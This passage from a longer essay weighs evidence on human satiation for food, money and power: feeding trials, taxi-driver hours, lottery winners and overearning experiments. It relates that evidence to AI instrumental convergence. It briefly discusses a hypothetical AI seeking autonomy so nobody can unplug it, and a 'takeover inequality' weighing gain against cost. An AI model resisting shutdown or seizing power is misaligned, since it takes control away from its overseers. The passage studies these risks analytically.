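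Variety is another candidate. The psychologist Barbara Rolls and her colleagues found in the early 1980s that as people eat a food, they come to like it less, while their liking for other foods falls much less. This is sensory-specific satiety, and it is why a diner who turns down a second dinner may still accept dessert. The jays that lost interest in one food but not another behaved similarly. Sensory-specific satiety predicts that people will eat more when a meal contains more different foods, but this fits Hall's results badly. The excess was largest at lunch, and Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, counted an average of 4.1 separate items in the unprocessed lunches and only 3.6 in the ultra-processed ones. (The number of items is a crude measure of variety, however.)

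Brunstrom and colleagues reanalysed the solid food eaten at all 1,680 meals in the trial. People ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet but took in fewer calories, because they filled up on fruit and vegetables. The researchers suggest that people were partly seeking vitamins and minerals, and that ultra-processed meals were also more rewarding because they combined fat and carbohydrate more evenly. Eating speed may also matter. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer, so they could eat more before they felt full.

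The reanalysis lets us estimate how badly the stopping signal failed. The ultra-processed food that people ate contained 1.96 calories per gram, compared with 1.08 for the unprocessed food. If people had stopped at a fixed weight of food, they would have eaten 81% more calories on the ultra-processed diet. They ate 15% more, so they must have adjusted for most of the difference in calorie density.

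A simple model describes this adjustment. The figures in the reanalysis imply that people ate about 2,000 grams and 2,160 calories of solid food a day on the unprocessed diet, and about 1,270 grams and 2,490 calories on the ultra-processed one. Both days fit a rule of stopping when

w + 2.2E = 6,750

where w is grams eaten and E is calories eaten. The table compares this rule with stopping at 2,000 grams:

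| Calories per gram | Calories eaten if only weight counts | Calories eaten if weight and calories count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| 1.96 | 3,920 | 2,490 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 2,760 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 2,900 |

Someone who responds only to the weight of food takes in more and more calories as food becomes richer, while someone who also responds to calories, even imperfectly, never goes above about 3,070 a day (6,750 divided by 2.2). Two averages can't test a rule that was fitted to them, and the diets differed in other ways. But the model shows why the excess from a flawed signal can stay limited as long as part of the signal still tracks the resource itself.

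### Whether selection ever limited body fat

In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed what became known as the thrifty gene hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people who stored more fat were more likely to survive famines, so natural selection favored genes for storing it. Food scarcity still kept our ancestors thin, but modern abundance has removed that limit.

The biologist John Speakman thinks that natural selection set an upper limit on body fat, because fat ancestors were easier for predators to catch, and that this limit has since decayed. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, describe a system with two "intervention points". The body resists losing fat below the lower point and gaining it above the upper one, but does little in between. This would explain why Americans who gain 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays tend not to lose it again. According to Speakman's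 "drifty gene" hypothesis, weapons, fire and group living made early humans much safer from predators about two million years ago. Mutations that raised the upper point then did little harm, so they spread or disappeared by chance.

Speakman and Elmquist argue against thrifty genes. Famines probably became common only with farming, which is too recent for rare disasters to have changed many genes. Famines mostly kill young children and older adults, and there is no evidence that survivors are fatter than those who die. If storing a lot of fat had been such an advantage, nearly everyone should have inherited the tendency, but fewer than 40% of Americans are obese after decades of plentiful food. Some people are very thin and healthy without trying to be, which *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* calls constitutional thinness.

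The genetic evidence also gives little support to the thrifty account. A search of 112 genes linked to obesity found signs of positive selection in five, about as many as in a random set of other genes. Some of the favored variants promote leanness. This is weaker evidence for drift than it looks, because hundreds of genes each have a small effect on body fat, and selection spread over so many genes is hard to detect.

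Higginson and colleagues reject part of the drift account too. In their model, the risks of starvation and predation affect both thresholds, so safety from predators should have raised the lower one along with the upper one. The whole population would have become somewhat fatter, instead of some people becoming very fat while others stayed lean. They add that a fat ancestor would still have been worse at hunting and at competing for mates. Speakman and Elmquist reply that the link between the thresholds comes from the model's assumptions.

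Higginson and colleagues suggest that very rewarding food can now override an upper limit that selection only ever enforced weakly. This fits the feeding trials, in which people ate too much but still stopped, and it doesn't require the limit to have decayed. But it leaves more to explain about the most obese people. Hadza hunter-gatherers carry enough fat to live three to six weeks without food, while one severely obese patient survived a medically supervised fast of 382 days.

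### Drugs that change the stopping point

If appetite depends on signals inside the body, changing those signals should change how much people eat, even when the food supply stays the same. The clearest case is people born without working leptin, who are constantly hungry and become severely obese. Leptin injections greatly change their behavior and cause them to lose a lot of weight, as Speakman and Elmquist describe. In people who already make leptin, extra doses have only a modest effect. A lack of leptin seems to act as a signal of starvation, but a surplus does not seem to be a strong signal to stop eating.

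Newer drugs such as semaglutide imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that helps produce the feeling of fullness, and people who take them eat less and lose weight. This shows that the point at which a person stops eating can be changed, and that people can come to want less food even when the food around them stays the same. It doesn't show that a shortage of GLP-1 made them gain weight, because a treatment can work without correcting the original cause, as aspirin does for headaches.

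Mice that can't make the hormone leptin become enormously fat, but their weight eventually levels off. This isn't the maximum for a mouse, since removing another hormone as well makes them fatter still. Speakman and Elmquist suggest that the mice level off because they reach their upper intervention point. They may instead reach a weight at which their larger bodies burn everything they eat. In that case, their weight would be limited by rising energy use rather than by satiation.

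### Killing and keeping without using

Some behaviors continue long after they stop being useful. Predators sometimes kill far more prey than they eat, which biologists call surplus killing. In a 1972 paper, the zoologist Hans Kruuk argued that a full predator probably stops searching and hunting but does not stop catching and killing. Usually this makes little difference, because prey that can escape does so after the first attack. If the prey is trapped or stays where it is, the predator can keep killing without searching.

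*Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins Spheniscus magellanicus by Puma Puma concolor* describes an extreme case from Argentina. During the 2025–2026 breeding season, researchers found at least 961 dead penguins in island colonies, most with bites to the neck and little or no sign of having been eaten. Tracks, droppings and sightings pointed to a puma.

Not every apparent case of surplus killing is wasteful. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* describes a fox that killed many carp spawning in shallow water. He ate few of them at the time, but he let a female, probably his mate, take some, so he may have been storing food for a family. *Corkscrew Seals* notes that in most species with reported surplus killing, there is evidence that the predator meant to eat the prey later or was gaining practice. When the killing serves either purpose, satiation hasn't failed.

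People can also keep things long after they stop being useful. Hoarding disorder involves severe clutter and difficulty throwing things away, and doctors diagnose it only if it causes serious distress or interferes with daily life. Morein-Zamir and Ahluwalia (2023), in *Hoarding disorder*, put its prevalence at about 2%. *Hoarding Symptoms Are Not Exclusive to Hoarders* cites rates that rise from 2.3% in younger groups to 6.2% in older ones, and says that people rarely recover without treatment.

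Many people who hoard don't seek out unusual amounts of new things. *Prevalence, Comorbidity and Heritability of Hoarding Symptoms in Adolescence*, a study of Swedish twins, found that 2% of 15-year-olds had serious hoarding symptoms, but only 38% of that group acquired things excessively. Excessive acquisition was much more common among the diagnosed patients in *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder*, at 52 of the 58 with a recorded answer. For many of the teenagers, the problem seems to have been discarding things, and a person who never throws anything out can accumulate a lot while acquiring no more than other people do.

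The puma and the person with hoarding disorder come closest to having no stopping point, but neither is accumulating resources in the sense relevant to instrumental convergence, which is acquiring things because they are useful for other goals. The puma left the meat to rot. The person with hoarding disorder may no longer be able to cook in the kitchen or sleep in the bed, and an agent that collected things only for their usefulness would have cleared the rooms long before that point.

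## Whether people stop earning when they have enough

Money is a better test of accumulation than seeds or clutter because it doesn't spoil, takes up no room and helps with almost anything a person wants. Someone who turns down a chance to earn more may want little else that money can buy, or may value the time more. To tell these explanations apart, economists compare how people respond to higher hourly pay with how they respond to money they didn't have to work for.

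A pay rise affects working time in two ways. The substitution effect makes people work more, because an hour off now costs them more in lost pay. The income effect is the effect of being richer with the wage unchanged. It usually makes people work less, because they can afford more free time.

Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week at 20 dollars an hour and earns 800 dollars. When her pay rises to 25 dollars an hour, she cuts back to 36 hours and earns 900 dollars. She works less because the income effect has outweighed the substitution effect, but she still earns more. A fall in hours is therefore not enough to show that she has all the money she wants.

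A target earner works until he has made a fixed sum and then stops. A driver who wants 200 dollars a day works 10 hours at 20 dollars an hour and 8 hours at 25. Economists measure this response with the wage elasticity of hours, roughly the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in hourly pay. The driver's elasticity is −1, because a 1% rise in pay lets him reach 200 dollars in about 1% fewer hours. He behaves like Schoener's time minimiser, which goes home once it has its 240 units of food.

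His rule earns him 400 dollars for 18 hours of work over one poor day and one good day. If he worked 8 hours on the poor day and 10 on the good one, he would make 410 dollars in the same 18 hours. Standard economic theory predicts that people will work longer on the better-paid day when a change in pay is temporary. One good day hardly alters a person's lifetime wealth, so the income effect should be close to zero.

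### Taxi drivers and the daily target

Unlike most employees, many New York taxi drivers can choose their hours from day to day. They lease a cab for a fixed fee, usually for a 12-hour shift, keep the fares and stop when they like.

In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock and colleagues compared drivers' hours with their average hourly earnings in three samples, the largest of which covered 1,044 shifts. In two of the three, drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that drivers set themselves a daily income target and go home when they reach it. If drivers did exactly this, the elasticity of their hours with respect to hourly earnings would be −1, and for inexperienced drivers it averaged about that.

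The economist Henry Farber disputed this in a series of papers. One of his concerns was division bias, which Camerer and colleagues had also recognised. Researchers calculate hourly pay by dividing the day's income by the day's hours, so an error in the hours also distorts the pay. Suppose a driver earns 200 dollars in 10 hours every day, but his handwritten trip sheet sometimes shows 8 hours and sometimes 12. His pay then appears to be 25 dollars an hour on the days recorded as 8 hours and about 17 on those recorded as 12, so he looks like a perfect target earner even though his actual hours and pay never changed.

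Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this by estimating each driver's pay from what other drivers earned on the same day. The elasticities in their two larger samples became even more negative. But this method doesn't remove the effects of anything that affects all the drivers at once. On a very hot day, for example, many drivers might go home early, and those who stayed out would find passengers quickly. Drivers would then work shorter hours when pay was high, even if none of them had a target.

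In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber looked instead at whether a driver stopped work after each trip. Hours already worked predicted stopping, but income did not once he allowed for differences between drivers and other influences on the decision. The sample was small, though, and his estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of income.

Electronic meters later provided far more data. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, analysed about 5 million shifts by 8,802 New York drivers between 2009 and 2013. When he estimated pay from other drivers' earnings, the elasticity of hours with respect to pay was 0.59, meaning that drivers worked about 6% longer on a day when pay was 10% higher.

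| Study | Shifts | Elasticity from drivers' own recorded pay | Elasticity using other drivers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and colleagues | 70, 712 and 1,044 in three samples | −0.19 to −0.62 | −0.93 to −1.31 in the two larger samples |
| Farber | About 5 million | −0.10 | 0.59 |

The elasticity was 0.63 on night shifts and 0.37 on day shifts. Night drivers can more easily stay out when business is good, whereas day drivers have to hand over the cab.

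Farber also tested the popular idea that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers earn more, reach their income targets early and go home. He found that drivers earned no more per hour when it rained. Passengers occupied the cabs for 4.8% more of the time, but traffic was slower. There were still 7.1% fewer cabs on the road, and he concluded that some drivers stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

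A milder version of the target theory relies on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. If a driver treats earning less than his target as a loss, he stops exactly at the target only when the day's pay is fairly close to what he expected. On a very good day he carries on past it, and on a very bad one he gives up before reaching it. With the modest degree of loss aversion that Farber took from earlier experiments, a dollar below the target matters 1.5 times as much as a dollar above it. Drivers should then have behaved like target earners whenever pay was between about 14% below and 13% above what they expected, which was the case on about 98% of days. Yet even on the half of days when pay was closest to expectations, the elasticity was 0.38, far from −1.

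Some drivers fit the target theory better than others. About a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers in Farber's data had negative elasticities. He found that new drivers with low elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, while those who stayed learned to work longer on good days. Camerer and colleagues also found that inexperienced drivers had the elasticities closest to −1. Because the pattern fades with experience, it looks more like a mistake about how to earn money than a sign that drivers have enough of it.

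### Targets that move

Farber's results count against a fixed daily income target, but a driver's target might change with his expectations. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), Farber estimated drivers' targets from their behavior and found that the targets varied greatly from day to day. Most shifts also ended before the driver reached the target. He concluded that targets could not have an important influence on when drivers stopped.

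Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalysed Farber's earlier data and reached a different conclusion. In their model, drivers have targets for both hours and income, each equal to what the driver expects for that day of the week. They estimated these expectations from each driver's previous shifts, so a driver who usually earns more on Fridays has a higher income target on Fridays.

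They found that drivers responded most strongly to whichever target, hours or income, they reached second. Suppose a driver expects to earn 200 dollars in 10 hours. If the morning goes well, he has his 200 dollars after 8 hours but tends to keep working until about the tenth. If it goes badly, he has only 160 dollars after 10 hours and tends to stay out longer to earn the rest. Income therefore influences when he stops most on days that begin badly. An expected pay rise also raises his income target, so it gives him no reason to go home early.

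In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) examined how quickly such a target moves. They used data on 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 New York drivers in 2013 and compared drivers who had worked equally long, allowing for time, place and weather. After 8.5 hours, a driver had a 13.2% chance of stopping at the end of a trip. Earning 10% more that day, or about $26, raised this chance by only 0.4 percentage points, less than half the effect of working ten more minutes.

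When the money arrived also mattered. If the extra 26 dollars came in the eighth hour, the chance of stopping rose by 1.35 percentage points, but money from the first four hours had little or no effect. A fixed daily target can't explain this, because a dollar counts equally towards it whenever it is earned. Thakral and Tô suggest that drivers get used to their good luck. In their model, the target rises by about 40% of an unexpected gain within an hour and 90% within four hours. An unexpected 50 dollars would therefore raise the target by about 20 dollars after one hour and 45 dollars after four.

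Tiredness could account for some of this pattern. A driver who continues after a poor hour may still have plenty of energy, which would make him less likely to stop an hour later whether or not he had a target. But if Thakral and Tô are right, a driver's sense of what is enough rises almost as much as his earnings do within a single shift. He may go home early after a lucky hour because of such a target, but it can't limit what he earns over a year.

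*The Daily Grind* provides a more direct test by combining Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers' logbooks with randomly assigned cash payments. Drivers worked more on days when they needed cash, and their chance of stopping for the day jumped once they had earned what they needed that day. But the free cash had no effect on how much they worked. If they had stopped because their need for money was satisfied, a cash payment should have made them stop sooner. They seem instead to have set a target for their earnings from work, perhaps to keep themselves going.

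Even a rigid daily income target would limit only how much a driver works each day. A driver who makes exactly 200 dollars a day, 250 days a year, earns 2 million dollars in 40 years, and how much of that he accumulates depends on how much he saves.

### Permanent raises and windfalls

A permanent rise in pay adds much more to a person's lifetime wealth than a temporary one, which barely changes it. In *A Shred of Credible Evidence on the Long Run Elasticity*, Ashenfelter, Doran and Schaller studied New York taxi drivers after permanent fare increases in 1996 and 2004. They found that the elasticity of hours worked with respect to hourly pay was about −0.2, which means that a driver whose hourly pay rises by 10% works about 2% less and earns about 8% more.

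This figure still combines the income effect with the substitution effect. To isolate the income effect, researchers need to study people who become richer without a change in their wages, such as lottery winners. Lottery players may differ from other people, but winners are drawn from among them at random.

Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used administrative records to follow American lottery winners. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a given period, households earned about 50 cents less from work and paid 10 cents less tax on those earnings. They spent 60 cents more, which equals the extra dollar minus the lost pay plus the saved tax.

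Suppose a household earns 80,000 dollars a year and wins a prize worth 40,000 dollars a year. At the average rate, it would earn 20,000 dollars less, pay 4,000 dollars less tax and spend 24,000 dollars more. The extra spending shows that the household still wanted more of what money buys. It also wanted more free time, so it used part of the prize to replace earnings and work less.

The average doesn't show how many people stop working. Earnings would fall by a quarter if every such household cut back by a quarter, or if one in four stopped working and the rest earned the same as before. Golosov and colleagues found that households with higher incomes reduced their earnings by more, but those households also earned more to begin with.

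We can compare people's responses to unearned income by how much less they earn for each dollar they receive. Someone with a fixed target for total income would earn 100 cents less, because he no longer has to earn that dollar himself. The Kenyan drivers earned no less, and American lottery winners earned 50 cents less.

The same measure connects the lottery results to the taxi results. When pay rises permanently,

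e = s + m

where e is the elasticity of hours, s is the part due to the substitution effect and m is the change in earnings for each dollar of unearned income. For the pure target earner, s is 0 and m is −1, which gives the elasticity of −1. If New York taxi drivers responded to unearned income as lottery winners do, m would be −0.5. Their elasticity of −0.2 would then imply a substitution effect of 0.3. (This is a rough comparison, since it ignores taxes and combines drivers with whole households.) On these numbers, higher pay does pull people towards more work, but being richer pulls them somewhat harder towards less.

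Other lottery studies have found smaller income effects. Winners in Massachusetts (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001) and Sweden (Cesarini and colleagues, 2017) cut their earnings only modestly for each dollar they won. Some of the gap may come from how many years researchers spread a prize over. Suppose someone wins a million dollars and earns 10,000 dollars less each year afterwards. Ignoring interest, the prize is worth 50,000 dollars a year over 20 years, so the winner earns 20 cents less for each dollar of that yearly amount. Over 40 years the prize is worth 25,000 dollars a year, and the same cut in earnings becomes 40 cents per dollar.

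The American nonprofit OpenResearch gave low-income adults smaller sums, paid monthly for three years, and they worked somewhat less than a comparison group. Since the payments were temporary, recipients had good reason to keep their jobs. They also started with little, so the trial couldn't test what people do when they already have plenty. Lottery winners are a better test of that, although few prizes are large enough to buy everything the winner might want.

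### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Economic growth has acted like a permanent pay rise for whole countries. In the essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in advanced economies would be so much richer that a fifteen-hour working week would be enough.

Keynes was right that working hours would fall. Industrial workers in the late nineteenth century commonly worked about 60 hours a week, and a full-time week in most rich countries is now 40 hours or less. Adults in poor countries also work longer hours, on average, than adults in rich ones. But rich countries are still far from the fifteen-hour week he predicted, although they have become several times richer since 1930.

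The elasticity shows how strong an income effect Keynes needed. Suppose people begin with a 48-hour week and their hourly pay, after inflation, rises fivefold:

| Elasticity | Working week | Earnings compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 hours | 5 times as high |
| −0.2, as for the taxi drivers | 35 hours | 3.6 times as high |
| −0.72 | 15 hours | 1.6 times as high |
| −1, the pure target earner | 10 hours | The same |

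To cut their work week to fifteen hours, people would have to behave much more like target earners than the taxi drivers did after the fare increases. If their hours responded to pay with the same elasticity as the taxi drivers' hours, they would work about a quarter less and still earn more than three times as much. The actual change in hours in rich countries is closer to this than to Keynes's forecast. This comparison is only suggestive, because labor laws, taxes, trade unions and the number of women in paid work also changed over the century, and all of them affect hours.

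People in rich countries also spend more years in education and retirement than they did in 1930, so weekly hours understate how much less they work over a lifetime. Some people enjoy their jobs and would not want a fifteen-hour week at any wage. Others have gained much less from growth than the average person. There are also far more things to buy than there were in 1930, from air travel to medical treatments that did not yet exist.

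Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs that they feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others. He expected growth to satisfy the first kind, but thought the second might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. A family that wants a warm house can stop once the house is warm, but a family that wants a house in the best part of town has to outbid others whose pay has also risen, much as a bull elephant seal has to outgrow rivals that are growing too.

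## Competing values: how much wealth and power people want

Someone who turns down a chance to gain wealth or power may have no use for it, or may want it but care more about what they would have to give up. Suppose a nurse refuses 500 dollars for an extra Saturday shift that would make her miss her son's birthday. Her desire for money may be satiated, so that another 500 dollars is worth nothing to her, or she may have competing values and would like the money but cares more about the birthday.

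The hospital could find out which by changing the offer. It could raise the pay to 5,000 dollars, which might tempt a nurse with competing values but not a satiated one. It could also take away the price. If the payroll office discovers that it owes her 500 dollars, a nurse with competing values will collect the money, while a satiated nurse has no reason to bother. In symbols, she accepts an offer when

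v × x > M

where x is the number of dollars, v is the value she puts on one more dollar, and M is again the loss of other things she cares about. Satiation makes v zero, while competing values make M large. Some values may make M so large that no realistic sum outweighs it, as with Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank.

It is hard to have so much money that more would be useless, because a person who needs nothing for herself can still use it to help her sister or a charity. The American lottery winners spent part of every extra dollar, so they still had uses for more money.

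### Free money in 33 countries

The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked roughly 8,000 people in 33 countries how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life", whether or not it was realistic. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that people might have given smaller answers if they had thought about the long hours, risks or crimes that a fortune can involve. The researchers therefore asked them to choose a prize in an imaginary lottery and told them that every prize had the same odds. The eight prizes increased tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world, and Bain and Bongiorno reasoned that anyone with unlimited wants should choose it.

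Only a minority in every country chose the largest prize, 100 billion dollars, from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia. The American figure was 32%, according to Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*. Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire* reports that in 86% of the countries, most people thought 10 million dollars or less would be enough. Choices peaked between 1 million and 10 million dollars and fell to a small number at 1 billion, but many more people chose 100 billion. This looks like two groups, one with a fairly modest sum in mind and one that wants as much as it can get, rather than one population whose wants gradually fade.

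Some people who choose a modest lottery prize may do so because of competing values rather than satiation, since winning money takes no effort but having it can still cause trouble. A satiated person has no reason to prefer 10 million dollars to 100 billion, because she could leave the surplus in the bank. Someone who picks the smaller prize at equal odds may expect the larger one to harm her. In *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel found this expectation in five studies with 1,504 participants. The happiness people expected from an imagined lottery win was highest at about 10 million pounds and lower for larger wins. Perhaps they pictured begging relatives, kidnappers or the work of managing a fortune.

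Concern for other people, however, is a reason to choose the top prize. Someone who cared a lot about malaria could take 100 billion dollars, keep 10 million and spend the rest on mosquito nets. People who chose the top prize were more likely to say that they would use it to help others. But Bain found that they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other people did, and Reynolds notes that most of them would still have spent the money on themselves.

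People also give up nothing by answering an imaginary question modestly. The phrase "ideal life" directs their attention to personal comfort, and they may not have worked out what the sums would buy. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* gives the example of a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78. For her, 1 million dollars comes to 25,000 dollars a year, which is a small budget for an absolutely ideal life, although she could keep her job and have this on top of her pay.

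People may also raise the amount of wealth they want once they reach it. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) quotes a historian's account of the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, who each promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth but kept going after they reached it.

Economists who objected to the survey cited Richard Easterlin, who used American data from 1975 to 1991 on whether people owned and wanted ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home. He concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes, leaving people about two goods short of what they want. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, by Bain and Bongiorno, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people. According to Bain's summary in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial proportion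 had none. This is partly because the list has only ten goods, so someone who owns all ten can't report wanting anything else. The more useful finding is that only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the amount people want is not fixed.

### Diminishing returns without a stopping point

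Researchers have studied whether more money eventually stops improving people's lives. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but that their day-to-day emotional well-being levelled off at a comfortable income. Matthew Killingsworth later found no levelling off. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the evidence and concluded that emotional well-being levelled off among the least happy minority but kept rising with income for most people.

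In these studies well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income. If y is a person's income and a is a constant, her well-being is

W = a × ln(y)

Each doubling of income then adds the same amount. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 dollars a year helps as much as going from 500,000 to 1 million, although the second step takes ten times as much money. One more dollar adds a/y, which gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero. These are diminishing returns without satiation, and a person with this curve would always take free money. (The curve compares people with different incomes, so it may not show exactly what a raise would do for any one of them.)

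Such a person stops earning only because earning more means giving up other things she values. If each extra dollar takes c units of well-being in lost time and effort, she should stop when a/y, the well-being she gains from another dollar, has fallen to c, which happens at an income of a/c. If c halves, she should earn twice as much before she stops, so a drop in what she gives up changes her stopping point far more than it changed the wintering bird's. An agent with the logarithmic curve that could earn each dollar with a thousandth of the effort would stop at a thousand times as much money. This limit loosens as the agent becomes more capable, at least when the limit comes from effort. If it comes from harm to other people, greater skill reduces that harm only if the agent looks for less harmful methods.

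### Power over others, or freedom from them

Power can mean influence over other people or freedom from their influence. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, Lammers and colleagues (2016) tested which of the two people want. The autonomy people felt power gave them predicted how much they wanted it, but the influence they felt it gave them did not. Gaining autonomy also reduced the desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

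If this is right, many people want power as a means to something else, and want it less once they have that thing. An employee may seek promotion so that nobody can cancel her holidays, then lose interest when her manager lets her set her own schedule, even though she has gained no control over anyone else.

How much power a person needs to be autonomous depends on what others can do. A shopkeeper in a country with honest courts can run her own affairs without ruling anybody, while a warlord surrounded by rivals may not feel free until none of them can defeat him. Omohundro's chess robot also has reason to seek a kind of autonomy, in which nobody is able to unplug it. For most people, the wish to be left alone is modest, because laws and contracts already supply much of what they need. But it would justify seizing a great deal of power if that were the only way to stop others from interfering.

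### Chocolates that nobody ate

People may also keep accumulating after they have all they want. Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tested this in *Overearning* (2013), using an artificial job without the usual reasons to save. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the procedure. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any leftovers home.

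High earners earned an average of 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3. When the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied, the most common answer was four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. The leftover chocolates therefore don't indicate that participants ate less than they wanted.

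These averages imply about 214 presses for a high earner and 300 for a low earner, who ended up with 2.5 chocolates. High earners worked less, but a high earner aiming for 4.3 chocolates would have stopped after 86 presses. High earners earned six times as much per press as low earners and did 29% less work, an elasticity of about −0.19. This is almost the same as the figure for New York taxi drivers after permanent fare increases, though that may be a coincidence. The taxi drivers could spend their extra earnings, however, while the participants left their extra chocolates uneaten.

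Hsee and his colleagues call this "mindless accumulation" and define it as working until one feels tired instead of until one has enough. On this account, participants had already earned all the chocolate they wanted and stopped because they got tired, which is a limit on their capability. An agent that made the same mistake but never got tired would keep accumulating.

The mistake is easy to correct, though. In another experiment, participants earned jokes and had to read all of them within three minutes, so each extra joke left less time for the rest. The ideal number averaged 6.6. Participants who started straight away earned 11.3, while those first asked to think about how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier. In a further study, some people could earn no more than 12 chocolates. They could still press the button, but they pressed it less than people without a limit and felt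 happier, so people were probably not pressing it for its own sake.

*When enough is not enough* (2020) describes two later laboratory experiments in which people again overearned, especially those who scored high on a measure of greed. In one of them, participants overearned less when they came back a second time, but still overearned. If overearning is mostly a failure to think ahead, a better planner should overearn less. Greedy participants may be an exception. A follow-up survey suggested that they overearn because they care more about pursuing wealth, not because they mind the work less.

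Hsee does not claim that his results apply directly to ordinary life. Outside the laboratory, savings may cover the costs of an illness or go to the saver's children, and it is hard to tell when someone has saved more than they need for these purposes.

### Why the very rich keep saving

The richest households come closest to a real test of how much wealth people want, because they have already met their ordinary needs. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) estimated in *Do the Rich Save More?* that saving rates in the United States ranged from zero in the bottom fifth of the income distribution to more than 25% in the top fifth. The difference remained when they used education and past or future earnings to estimate long-run income, so unusually good years don't fully explain it.

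Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, compared the wealth of Americans aged 48 to 62, including pensions and Social Security, with their lifetime earnings. Households in the bottom 60% of lifetime earners had wealth equal to about a quarter of those earnings. In the top 2%, wealth was slightly larger than lifetime earnings. Some of this wealth came from rising share and property prices, but without those gains the ratio was still 0.71 in the top 2% and about 0.20 in the bottom 60%. A Norwegian study by Fagereng and colleagues instead attributed the higher saving of the rich entirely to rising asset prices. However, that study ranked families by wealth, and Llanes and colleagues point out that its results for middle-aged families are much closer to their own when it ranks families by wealth within age groups.

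Carroll asked what the richest households save for. The top 1% in his data showed no clear sign of running down their wealth in old age, as they should if they were saving to spend. If they were saving for their children, childless people should behave differently, but almost none of the wealthy childless elderly reported spending more than their income. Only 4% of the richest households listed an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving. Carroll calculated that Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion, would have had to spend more than $10 million a day on things that don't last to stop getting richer, assuming a 10% return.

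Carroll concludes that the very rich either value wealth for its own sake or get something from holding it, such as status or power. In the simplest version of his model, spending c over a lifetime is worth −1/c and keeping w is worth ln(w + 1). The value of further spending fades quickly, while the value of further wealth fades more slowly. The best division is the one where the last unit is worth the same either way:

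| Lifetime resources | Amount spent | Amount kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

Everyone in the table has the same preferences, yet the poorest person seems to have no interest in wealth and the richest seems obsessed with it. As Carroll points out, even a modest taste for owning wealth can produce this difference, as long as it fades more slowly than the taste for spending. We therefore can't predict how a person would behave with a great deal of wealth from how she behaves with little.

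Other explanations probably account for the saving of most households below the very top. Dynan and colleagues found more support than Carroll did for saving to leave bequests, and also point to the fear of medical bills late in life. The very richest are also an unusual sample, because someone who retires happily with 10 million dollars will probably never join them. Their saving shows that some people keep accumulating wealth, but it doesn't show that most people would.

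### What modest answers support

Thorstad's reply to the AI argument depends on people who want more but refuse it because of what taking it would do to others. Nobody loses anything in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery, so a person's choice can't show how she would weigh a victim's interests. In the takeover inequality, p × B > K + M, a modest answer suggests that B is small, because the person would gain little from owning everything, but it is almost no evidence about M. The survey therefore supports the satiation reply more than the competing-values reply, but only weakly, because the prizes were imaginary and Carnegie did not keep to his own target.

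The people who chose 100 billion dollars are a better group in which to look for competing values, because they wanted the largest prize on offer. They made up less than a quarter of the sample, but there were hundreds of them, and presumably very few had ever tried to take a fortune by force or fraud. Something other than modest wants must have restrained those who never tried. An Indonesian who wants 100 billion dollars and lives on her salary may think stealing is wrong, or she may have no way to get the money.

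## Limited capability: what people take when constraints weaken

A person who wants great wealth or political power may not pursue it because she can't get it and because trying would risk what she already has. If so, we would expect her to take more as she grows stronger or as others become less able to stop her.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

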